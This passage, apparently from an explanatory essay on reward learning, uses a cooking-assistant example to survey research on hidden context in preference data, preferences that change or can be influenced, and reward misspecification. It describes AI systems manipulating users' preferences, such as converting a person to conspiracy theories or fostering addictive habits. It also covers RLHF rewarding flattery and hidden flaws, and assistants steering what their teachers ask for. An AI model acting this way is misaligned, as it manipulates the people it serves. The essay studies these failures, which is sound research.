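The method also works for some people who decide badly. Ruth can go by smell and never look at the date, as long as the assistant knows this or has a suitable list of possible shortcuts to check. But the assistant must know how likely the food is to have gone off given the evidence Ruth uses, and assume that she knows it too. If she is over-anxious and puts the chance at 10% when it is really 4%, the assistant will conclude that she considers bad food 24 times as bad as waste. The method also assumes that she is unsure only about the chicken,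 so it can't help if she is unsure how much she minds waste.

### When the wording decides

All these results assume that there is a true R, θ* or c for the learner to find. There may not be one if Ruth has no view until somebody asks her.

Suppose the assistant words the farm question in two ways. Sometimes it asks whether she would like to get to know one local farm or buy from several, and she chooses one farm 90% of the time. At other times it asks whether she would rather depend on a single farm or spread the risk, and she chooses one farm only 20% of the time. If the assistant pools the answers without recording the wording, the Bradley-Terry fit depends on how often it used each version:

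| Share of questions about getting to know a farm | Answers in favour of one farm | Fitted lead for one farm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 1.15 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 |

Whoever writes the questionnaire therefore determines which option wins. Depending on the mix of questions, 10,000 answers could make the assistant extremely confident of either of two opposite conclusions about the same person.

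If the assistant recorded the wording of each question, it would see that Ruth's preference depends on it, with a lead of 2.20 for one farm under the first wording and a lead of 1.39 for several farms under the second. It could then predict her answers well. But it also has to order vegetables for her, and neither wording is present when it does. If Ruth hadn't realised that a storm could wipe out a single farm's crop, there would be some reason to trust her second answer more, because the question brought up something relevant. If she already knew both facts and each question merely brought one to mind, it is much harder to say which answer is the mistake.

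### A vote among contexts

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general result about such cases. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model, such as which annotator answered, what they took the instructions to mean, the day of the week, or an unrecorded wording.

They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of options compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. With only two options, the winner is whichever gets more than half the answers, as in the table. With three, which of two options ranks higher can also depend on the third.

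Suppose that 60% of the time the wording makes Ruth rank one farm first, several farms second and the supermarket last. The other 40% of the time, it makes her rank several farms first, the supermarket second and one farm last. One farm beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its score is 60%. Several farms beat one farm only 40% of the time but always beat the supermarket, so their score is (40% + 100%)/2, or 70%. The fit puts several farms ahead by 0.31. If the assistant took the supermarket off the list, the fit would put one farm ahead by 0.41, although Ruth's answers about the two farm options would not change.

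Siththaranjan and colleagues focus mainly on differences between people. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants that asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users are too well off to qualify and find the information a slight nuisance, with a reward of −1, while it is worth 10 to the other 20%. The average reward is 1.2, so a chatbot maximising the average should mention the grants. But users prefer not to hear about them by four to one, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives the information a reward of −1.39 relative to other content. The comparisons show which option each user prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using comparisons alone can always rank options by their average reward when there is hidden context. A Bradley-Terry fit does rank them correctly if the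 context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others.

The average over students at least describes real people, and a developer could survey them to find out how many are on low incomes. In the farm example, the average over Ruth's two wordings reflects how often the assistant happened to use each one. Even if the assistant could measure her exact reward under both wordings, it would have no natural way to weight them.

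Changing the algorithm would not supply these proportions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a way to reweight the Bradley-Terry fit so that it respects majority preferences between pairs of options. In the example with three options, that would make one farm the winner again, but only because 60% of the questions favoured it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem of combining conflicting preferences, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

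A learner may at least be able to detect the conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They did not tell the model that the annotators had followed different instructions. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in reward when the researchers used only the helpfulness labels and 77% with only the harmlessness labels, but 53% with both.

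They also tried scoring each response near the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that annotators are likely to disagree about. With an ordinary reward model, the harmful response outscored the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With another version of the new method, this share fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

This depends on finding a pattern across many different comparisons. If the assistant knows only that Ruth chose one farm 76% of the time, it can't tell whether two wordings pulled her in opposite directions or she leaned mildly towards one farm throughout. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a similar limit for groups of people. When annotators have different preferences, a learner can't identify the hidden types of annotator from choices between pairs, and needs rankings of at least three responses.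 The range of rewards would also show only that something was wrong with the farm question, not which farm the assistant should order from.

### Is the true reward something to find?

One response is that the "true" reward in an assistance game is a construction. On this view, Ruth has several partial ideas of what she wants, each clear enough in the situations she is used to, but she has no overall objective until somebody combines them.

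This affects how the assistant should treat even a firm answer. Suppose it asks what matters most about her dinners, and she says that they should be cheap. It asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. If she knows her own R, the assistant needs no further answer and can serve rice and beans every night. If her answer is a simplification that works in ordinary circumstances, the assistant should ask about cheap dinners that lack something her cheap dinners usually have. It could ask about a free dinner that her children won't eat, or one so dull that she ends up ordering a takeaway.

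These are better questions, but the assistant still needs a rule for combining the answers. It could give the two wordings about farms equal weight, which would put one farm ahead by 0.20. It could accept only preferences that hold under both wordings, in which case she has none. Or it could show her both arguments together and go by her answer, though that might depend on which argument came first. Her 10,000 answers don't favour any of these rules. To choose one, the designer has to make another normative assumption, about what should count as Ruth's preference.

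## Which preferences count when the teacher changes?

Suppose Ruth gives up meat in March and tells the assistant to refuse if she ever asks for it again. In June she asks for a burger. The assistant can follow her March instruction or her June request, and she was neither careless nor confused when she made either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with a similar case, then adds that the assistant may be the reason the person changed their mind. If Ruth's assistant learned in training that people are happier when it soothes their worries about food than when it reminds them of their resolutions, it may have spent April and May soothing her worries about eating meat.

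### A reward function that can move

Carroll and colleagues model this with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The ordinary version has a set of states S, a set of actions A, probabilities T for how each action changes the state, and one reward function. Theirs adds a set Θ of states of mind that the person could be in, and each state of mind θ has its own reward function R_θ. The probabilities become

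T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action a can change the person as well as the world. θ covers anything that affects how she would rate an action, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences.

Each R_θ assigns a reward to what happens at any time, including when the person is in a different state of mind. In March, for example, Ruth has a view about what the assistant should do in June. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

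In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his usual self. He rates each step like this:

| Who is judging | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Bob currently wants never to be shown this material, even if he later becomes a believer. If he did become a believer, he would want always to be shown it, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

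A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The first step scores -100 because Bob judges it by his present preferences, but each later step scores +100 because he judges it as a believer. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100.

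If the developer fixes the reward function at the start, the system gains nothing by changing it. The system then leaves Bob alone if he doesn't yet believe in conspiracy theories. But if he was already a believer when the developer fitted the reward function, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and would convert him again if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Refitting the reward function every month might not help, because a believer who sees nothing but conspiracy theories will keep asking for them.

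Holding the system to a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that it will leave those preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, but once he is a poet he hates it, which the example represents as a penalty of 10 per step. The system will still keep him there, because his original goal didn't depend on enjoying it. Parfit's work is one reason Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct answer to what is best for a person whose preferences change.

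### Eight choices of judge

They compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximise:

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Any change that makes later selves satisfied enough to repay its cost | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, about everything that happened | Any change that produces a satisfied final self | Converts Bob even with one step to plan for |
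| Initial reward | The person at the start | Any change that serves the original aims | Locks in a believer, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the system | Changes those selves would approve of | Still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development as it would have been | None | Often permits only doing nothing |
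| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Changes that come with an immediate reward | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Whatever that self approves of | The designer may pick badly |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Changes that no self rates below doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last, their own proposal, stands for "unambiguous desirability". It works well for Taylor, who is stuck deciding between cooking and teaching. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to staying stuck, so the system may encourage one. It does nothing for Bob, which seems right. But an assistant under this rule could not encourage Ruth to eat less salt if any self she might become would resent it.

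Carroll and colleagues match these notions to current practice, using many simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward. RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because annotators compare responses after reading them, so a response can get a better rating by flattering the annotator or hiding its own flaws. If the annotators are rating other people's conversations, training rewards the model for influencing the annotators rather than the people in the conversations.

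Carroll and colleagues argue that changing the numbers would not fix real-time reward. If Bob rated conversion at −10,000 to show how bad it would be for him, the believer could raise his own numbers in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. They also describe a case in which maximizing real-time reward goes against a preference that never changes. Suppose Ruth rates a plain dinner 5 and a spicy one 0. Spicy food puts her in a generous mood, in which she rates the next dinner 25 if it is plain and 20 if it is spicy. She prefers plain food in either mood. Ten plain dinners score 50, but nine spicy ones followed by a plain one score 185, so the assistant mostly serves her the food she likes less.

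The example of Diana shows that a more sophisticated formula would not solve the problem. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being left alone at +10 and being nudged at −100. Once energised, she rates them at −100 and +100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Bob's numbers are the same. Many people would protect Bob from conversion but let the trainer nudge Diana, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both. The designer would have to add something the rewards leave out, such as whether the system changes people by misleading them.

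### Planning further ahead

Researchers have recommended both shorter and longer planning horizons to discourage unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues show that either can work or backfire. Suppose the assistant can get Ruth hooked on a brand of ready meals. Getting her hooked takes two evenings, each with a reward of −10. After that she enjoys the meals, but a little less each time, with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and so on. Ordinary dinners earn 1 each. An assistant that plans for one evening can't get her hooked, and over 2 to 5 evenings ordinary dinners earn a higher total reward. Getting her hooked is the best plan with a horizon of 6 to 15 evenings. From 16 evenings on, ordinary dinners are again the better plan.

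The influence stops being worthwhile in this example because Ruth's enjoyment fades. If it doesn't fade, a longer horizon makes the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues prove this for cases with two reward functions, predictable effects and an irreversible change. In those cases, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the change once its horizon is long enough, provided the changed person's long-run average satisfaction would be higher than any possible without the change.

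YouTube explored longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but loses trust later. A longer horizon could also let a system create addictive patterns, which take longer to establish. Even a recommender that chooses only the next video can act as if it had a long horizon. If it chooses the video it expects to lead to the longest session, and its developer keeps retraining it on the results, then under ideal conditions it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

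### Changes that nobody influences

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid the question of who should judge. In their online assistance game, the reward in each round depends on Ruth's θ in that round, which she knows. The values of θ are set in advance and the assistant can't alter them, so it can't gain by changing her.

They measure success by comparison with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. One policy tells Ruth which signal to give for each preference, and the other tells the assistant how to respond to each signal. Over T rounds, the regret is

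α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward achieved),

with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have satisfied Ruth on 90% of evenings, the guarantee is therefore for about 57%. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, turn out to be the same.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give both players learning methods with regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if Ruth and the assistant agree in advance on a code that lets her announce a new policy. Ruth has to follow her half of the method, which includes some fairly heavy computation.

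This kind of regret takes the preferences that occurred as given, so it stops being informative once the assistant can affect them. In Bob's case, over ten steps and with α set to 1 for simplicity, a system that leaves him alone has no regret, since that was the best response to the Bob it had. A system that converts him loses 110 on the first step compared with leaving him alone, and nothing after that, because it gives the believer what he wants. Its regret is still 110 after a thousand steps, so both systems pass.

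Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure for such cases, called policy regret. It compares the learner's total with what another policy would have earned if the world had reacted to that policy instead. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that the standard measure has no natural interpretation when the other side adapts. But in Bob's case policy regret makes the problem worse, because it counts leaving him alone as a missed opportunity. Converting him would have earned 800 instead of 100, so the system that left him alone now has a regret of 700.

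Low policy regret is also hard to guarantee. Arora and colleagues prove that no method can ensure that average policy regret falls to zero if the world's response can depend on everything the learner has ever done. Some methods can ensure it if the response depends only on a limited number of recent actions, for instance if Ruth's tastes depend only on her last five dinners.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have a similar negative result for assistance games. Suppose Ruth may want any of ten dishes but has only nine signals. A fixed code chosen in hindsight to leave out the rarest wish is right at least 90% of the time. But an opponent who chooses each wish after studying how Ruth and the assistant have played so far can always find one that they will get right at most half the time. The regret is then at least 40 dinners in every 100, and about 7 in every 100 even against the 63% benchmark.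 Ruth's preferences are not chosen to defeat her, so a real assistant might do much better. But any guarantee for preferences that react to the assistant has to assume something about how they react.

### Steering what it learns

An assistant could also influence the evidence it learns from. But if it updates its beliefs correctly, it can't expect to push them in a chosen direction. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth wants stew, it must expect its estimate after asking her to average 50% too. This seems to rule out rigging the answer.

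Armstrong argues in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that an assistant can follow the rules of probability and still have a reason to influence what its teacher wants. Suppose the assistant's task is to make whichever dinner Ruth names. A successful stew is worth 5 and a successful pasta 8, because pasta is easier to get right. If she is equally likely to name either, the assistant expects 6.5. If it can talk her into pasta, it expects 8. Persuading her requires no false beliefs and breaks no rule of probability, because what she says determines which dinner is worth making. Such rewards are not unusual. Armstrong compares this one to the reward of a medical system that may operate only with the patient's consent, and therefore has a reason to persuade the patient to give it.

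The AI researcher Rohin Shah, whose comment had prompted the post, replied that an assistance game contains a true reward function that the assistant can't alter, so an optimal assistant would have no reason to rig the process of learning about it. Armstrong agrees that nobody can rig the process of learning about something they can't influence. But "start at 50% and update on what the programmer says" looks like such a process even though the machine can influence what the programmer says. Shah accepts that learning a reward function by updating beliefs about it has many unsolved problems.

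A person's stated preferences can depend on what has already happened to them. Most people would say no if asked whether they want heroin, but they might say yes if someone gave them heroin first and then asked. A learner that assumes people know their own reward function has to find one that fits both answers. One candidate is a reward function under which people who have been forced to take heroin are glad of it, so the learner might decide that forcing it on them is the best policy. It could reach this conclusion without giving anyone heroin, just by predicting what they would say.

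Armstrong then replaces heroin with strawberries. Someone feels sick at the thought of eating them, but would come to love them after a few tries. Most of us would be happy for the assistant to argue gently for strawberries. As with heroin, the person says no before trying them and yes afterwards, so the learner needs a further assumption to separate the two cases. Armstrong thinks people have to supply it from their own judgements about the difference between persuading and forcing.

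### Measured changes

Researchers have begun to measure how AI systems change what people want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared whether people had first asked for a human or for AI.

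Answers given straight after a conversation may not last, so they also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The change depended on what they had been assigned to talk about:

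| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that the conversations caused the shift towards AI. Only people with personal topics showed a clearly larger fall in choosing a human than the non-personal group. Shi and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end, but the researchers did not randomize the amount of validation, so it may not be the cause. The trial recorded only what people said they would do, not whom they turned to.

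Other studies have found changes that fit this picture but show less about the cause. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to an AI model and told it more about themselves over the sessions, whichever version they used. The researchers do not claim that one caused the other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week study with 12 sessions, and its title gives the main result.

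*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit such effects. A designer would estimate how a person's preferences would develop under a baseline policy, measure how far the system moves them from that path, and cap both the total distance and the distance per step. If nobody can observe the preferences, the designer can compare the choices people make in a fixed situation. In the OpenAI trial, personal conversations moved the share choosing AI by 12.8 percentage points, with the non-personal group as the baseline. The cap limits the size of a change, not its direction, so it would apply equally to strawberries and heroin if the shift in choices were the same. The result also depends on the choice of baseline.

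### Changed, or better informed?

The people in Shi and colleagues' experiments may have learned something. After five minutes with the AI, they rated it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Those who had originally wanted a human now rated its support as highly as those who had chosen AI had rated it beforehand. If they had always wanted a supportive listener and had underestimated the chatbot, then they changed their belief about where to find support, not their preference for it. That explanation is plausible for the short experiments but less complete for the month-long trial, because people who come to rely on a chatbot may also lose the habit of confiding in friends, and they wouldn't have learned from the conversations what harm that might do.

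Ruth's choices alone can't show whether she discovered that she liked chilli or came to like it. Suppose stew is worth 5 to her. In the first case, chilli has always been worth 8 to her, but she thinks it is worth 3 until she has tried it a few times. In the second, chilli really is worth 3 to her at first, and eating it raises the value to 8. With β = 1, she picks chilli over stew 12% of the time at the start and 95% of the time at the end in both cases, and the probabilities can be made to match at every point in between. This is a case of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, with a mistaken belief in place of a bias. But the assistant should act differently in the two cases. In the first, Ruth was missing out, and serving chilli sooner would have helped her. In the second, she was right to refuse it, and the assistant changed her tastes without being asked to.

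An experiment could distinguish these two stories if it measured enjoyment as well as choices. If Ruth enjoys her first bowl of chilli as much as her tenth, she discovered a taste she already had. If she enjoys each bowl more than the last, the taste is probably new. This test assumes that her enjoyment measures what she wants. Derek would object, since he wanted to write poems whether or not he enjoyed it. The test also wouldn't help with heroin, which may feel good the first time.

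Asking Ruth about the change brings back the problem of who should judge. One way to ask is to follow *PRISM-X* (2026), which showed 530 people their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI model should behave, asked whether these still represented their preferences, and let them edit the text. This records whether people have changed, and in what direction. But the later self always does the editing, and a converted Bob would willingly correct what his earlier self had written.

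Carroll and colleagues would generally not count a change of belief as a change of reward. They suggest that a designer could judge every outcome by how the person would rate it with correct beliefs. That might be enough for Bob, if the conspiracy theories are false. It doesn't resolve Ruth's case, because in June she still knows everything about meat that she knew in March and wants the burger anyway.

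## How can a teacher prepare a system for unforeseen situations?

Ruth had clear views about meat in both March and June, and the assistant only had to decide which of them counted. When her father dies, the assistant has to feed sixty people in a church hall, but she has taught it only about weekday dinners for four.

She may not know the facts about the hall, such as whether it has an oven or enough chairs. She may not know what the assistant can do, such as whether it can get sixty hot meals delivered at the same time. She may also have to make trade-offs she has never made before, such as whether to serve the smoked eel her father loved or something his guests would enjoy.

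### What weekday dinners leave open

Suppose the reward for a dinner is a weighted sum of its features. When Ruth chooses between dinners A and B, the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)),

where φ lists a dinner's features and w their weights. If A and B score the same on a feature, that feature drops out, whatever its weight.

One feature might be how awkward the food is to eat. Ruth's family always sits at a table, so every weekday dinner scores 0 for awkwardness. In a hall with few chairs, stew scores 1 and sandwiches score 0. If tastiness has a weight of 1 and awkwardness a weight of −3, stew with a tastiness of 3 is worth 0, and sandwiches with a tastiness of 1 are worth 1. An assistant that gives awkwardness a weight of 0 will serve stew to people who are standing. It can't learn the correct weight from weekday dinners, because weights of −3, 0 and 3 all predict the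 same choices.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a second environment lets features vary in ways that the first doesn't, then some wrong reward function fits all the feedback anyone could give in the first environment and fails in the second. They construct it by adding a large enough amount to the true weights in a direction that never varies in the first environment. They also drew 200 small grid maps at random and found that, even with every optimal demonstration, some maps left only a narrow range of possible rewards while others left a wide one.

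Features that always vary together cause a similar problem. In Ruth's kitchen, the cheap dinners are also the home-made ones. If one of these dinners gains 2 points, cheapness could account for all of the gain or none of it. The assistant will need to know how much cheapness counts when it evaluates a caterer's cheapest menu, which isn't home-made.

Chance can also hide what a person values. Suppose Ruth often orders the catch of the day, which is cod half the time and mackerel the other half. A system can learn from her orders only what the two are worth to her on average. If that is 2, cod could be worth 4 and mackerel 0, or the other way round. The difference doesn't matter until she moves to a fishmonger who sells only cod. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what various kinds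 of evidence leave undetermined in this way. In their framework, data are good enough for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. Ruth's weekday orders may therefore be good enough for choosing weekday dinners but not for choosing food for a funeral. Skalse and Abate conclude that data sources like these are too ambiguous to guarantee that a learned reward function will work in a different environment.

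### A written objective as evidence

A teacher who writes the reward function by hand has the same problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function has no penalty for lava. If the robot takes that function literally, it may drive into any lava it meets.

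Their remedy is to treat the reward function she wrote, called the proxy, as evidence about the one she wanted. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β·w*·φ̃).

Here w̃ is the proxy's weights, w* the true weights and M̃ the training environment. φ̃ is the average feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy produces in that environment, and β is how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with proxies as the options. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

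P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*)·exp(β·w*·φ̃) / Z̃(w*),

where Z̃(w*) adds up exp(β·w*·φ̃) over all the proxies the designer could have written.

Suppose Ruth writes a scoring rule for weekday dinners that penalises chilli, and the rule decides whether the assistant serves a hot dish or a mild one. The assistant initially thinks she is equally likely to value chilli at +1 or −1. With β = 3, the probability that she dislikes chilli rises to 95%, because if she liked it, a rule rewarding chilli would have given her better dinners. But none of her weekday recipes contains shellfish, so any score for shellfish would have produced the same dinners. If the assistant initially gave a one-third probability to each of −10, 0 and 10 as the value she places on shellfish, it should keep those probabilities, even if her rule gives shellfish a score of 0.

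Z̃ is hard to calculate because the learner has to work out how it would behave under every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a shortcut in which the learner works out its behaviour under the actual proxy, pretends that the designer demonstrated this behaviour β times, and applies ordinary IRL.

### Acting on the remaining doubt

Knowing that shellfish might be worth anything from −10 to 10 makes no difference if the assistant simply maximises the average. Suppose a familiar buffet is worth 3, and a seafood buffet is worth 4 plus whatever shellfish is worth. The seafood buffet averages 4, so the assistant would serve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the system sample a set of possible weights and choose the plan ξ with the best worst case:

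ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w·φ(ξ).

The seafood buffet could be worth as little as −6, so the assistant serves the familiar one.

They tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of each test map. The cautious robot drove into lava in fewer runs than one that took the proxy literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, the cautious robot went to the target that both recognised. Caution still helped in a harder version where the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each cell. Both robots did much worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake some of the lava for the target.

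Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer happens to set all of option B's features to zero, the robot will choose B unless A is better under every reward function it considers possible. Of the reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features seen in training worked best. They suggest this was because the robot could usually find a route much like its training routes. Ruth's assistant may have no familiar option, because any meal for sixty is unlike a weekday dinner. If it uses doing nothing as its reference point instead, it may not provide lunch for the mourners at all.

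Caution also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. The method can't be expected to work unless the set of possible rewards includes one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also generated the proxy rewards themselves, so the results don't show how well the model of the designer fits real people, who may make the same mistake repeatedly.

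Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the true reward come from a different set of functions than the proxies, so Ruth could write a simple rule even if what she wants is complicated. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also plans for the worst case, either at each step or over the whole plan. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then infers a single true reward from them. Ruth could write one rule for weekdays and another for birthday parties.

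### Teaching in several settings

Larian and colleagues also choose the environments in which to teach. Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, uses the same greedy approach as Brown and Niekum's algorithm, but in two stages. It first picks environments until they cover every constraint on the reward that feedback in any training environment could provide. It then picks pieces of feedback from those environments.

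Suppose the assistant has six things to learn about Ruth's tastes. It can learn the first four from weekday dinners, the fourth and fifth from a picnic, and the third, fifth and sixth from a party. The method picks weekday dinners first and then the party, which adds the fifth and sixth. It skips the picnic, which would add nothing new.

In each of two simulated domains, Larian and colleagues generated 50 maps with the same reward function and held 10 back for testing. In the simpler domain, the learner had no regret on the held-back maps, whichever type of feedback it received. In the other, which included lava, its regret was close to zero. A learner given the same amount of feedback, chosen at random from across the training maps, did substantially worse in both domains. Random comparisons were often wasted in the lava domain because the two routes being compared rarely differed in how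 much lava they crossed. Emergency stops were more informative there because they tended to come just before the robot entered the lava.

These results show that choosing environments and feedback carefully helps. They don't measure how much worse teaching in a single environment would be, because the random feedback also came from several environments. The argument against using a single environment is based on the theorem and the sampled maps.

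The teacher also has to know the true reward and how every training environment works. She doesn't need to know the test environments, but the method assumes that they come from the same distribution as the training ones. If Ruth has taught the assistant at forty dinner parties, this assumption is reasonable for the next dinner party but much less reasonable for a funeral.

A learner can take over some of the teacher's work by choosing the environments itself. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner starts with a list of possible dynamics, the ways actions might affect the world. It first asks for demonstrations under each one. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it asks for demonstrations where good behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward it is least certain about. In experiments,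 the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward function that transferred equally well.

After n rounds, the loss under the worst of the listed dynamics shrinks roughly as 1/n. A longer list can lengthen the first phase but doesn't slow this rate. For dynamics that aren't on the list, the loss shrinks at the same rate, but only down to a floor that further demonstrations can't lower. Villin and colleagues also assume that the expert acts on a fixed reward, with any mistakes adding to the loss in proportion to how much they reduce the expert's reward. So the assistant could ask Ruth to cater a picnic, but it would learn her preferences about picnics only if she already acted on them.

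### Why no guarantee covers every setting

Even a very small error in the reward can cause an arbitrarily large loss in some situations. Suppose the assistant gives tastiness and speed of service a weight of 1 each, while Ruth's true weights are 1 and 1.1. For each guest, menu A is 10.5 points tastier than menu B but 10 points slower. The assistant scores A higher by 0.5 points per guest, but under Ruth's true weights B is better by 0.5. Serving A therefore loses 30 points with sixty guests and 30,000 with sixty thousand. The loss has no upper limit unless the number of guests is limited.

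Hong and colleagues make the same point about environments whose dynamics amplify small errors. This is why their theorem on modelling error limits the error in the reward parameters but does not cover performance in a new environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which using several training environments doesn't remove the problem. The environments differ enough to identify the reward in principle, but the experts are only approximately optimal, and the learned reward does very badly in a new environment.

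A guarantee therefore has to limit the possible environments, for instance to those on a list or those that resemble the training environments. Ruth can limit the number of guests. But a list can include only situations that somebody has thought of, and she may most need help with the ones nobody thought of.

### What annotators think the system can do

So far Ruth's choices have depended only on the food, but they may also depend on what she thinks the assistant can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short road along a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer road well away from the cliff. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the car learns that preference but not how to drive perfectly, it may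 drive off the cliff.

In their belief-based model, the probability that an annotator prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·(G₁ − G₂))), where G = Σ γᵗ·A_belief(sₜ, aₜ).

α plays the same role as β in the Bradley-Terry model, and γ discounts later steps. A_belief is how much better an action is than what the annotator expects the system to do in that state, assuming that it behaves as expected afterwards. The usual model adds up only the rewards that appear in the clip.

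Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 1, going over the edge −1, and taking the longer road 0. An annotator who thinks the car has a 90% chance of surviving the cliff road values that road at 0.8. With α = 3, this annotator prefers it to the longer road 92% of the time. If the car's real chance is 40%, the cliff road is worth −0.2, and an annotator who knew this would prefer it only 35% of the time.

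Dandekar and colleagues also bound how much a mistaken belief can cost. They compare it with an ideal belief, which is one that leads to the best system that training on those pairs of clips could produce. If the annotator's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal one by δ, the trained system's expected return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ).

In the cliff example δ is 1, so with γ = 0.9 the bound on the loss is 10. A refined version accounts for how often the system faces the choice. This car faces it only once, at the start, so the refined bound is 1. The actual loss is 0.2. The simple bound assumes that the preferences between single actions are error-free and that the system can learn the right response to each state separately. It doesn't cover neural networks, in which a correction in one state can change behaviour in others.

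The researchers then trained simulated cars on a grid with two cliffs. Some cars made a share of their moves at random, and simulated annotators assumed various shares when they compared routes. The table gives the average return after training:

| Random moves the annotator assumes | Car makes none | Car makes 10% | Car makes 30% | Car makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
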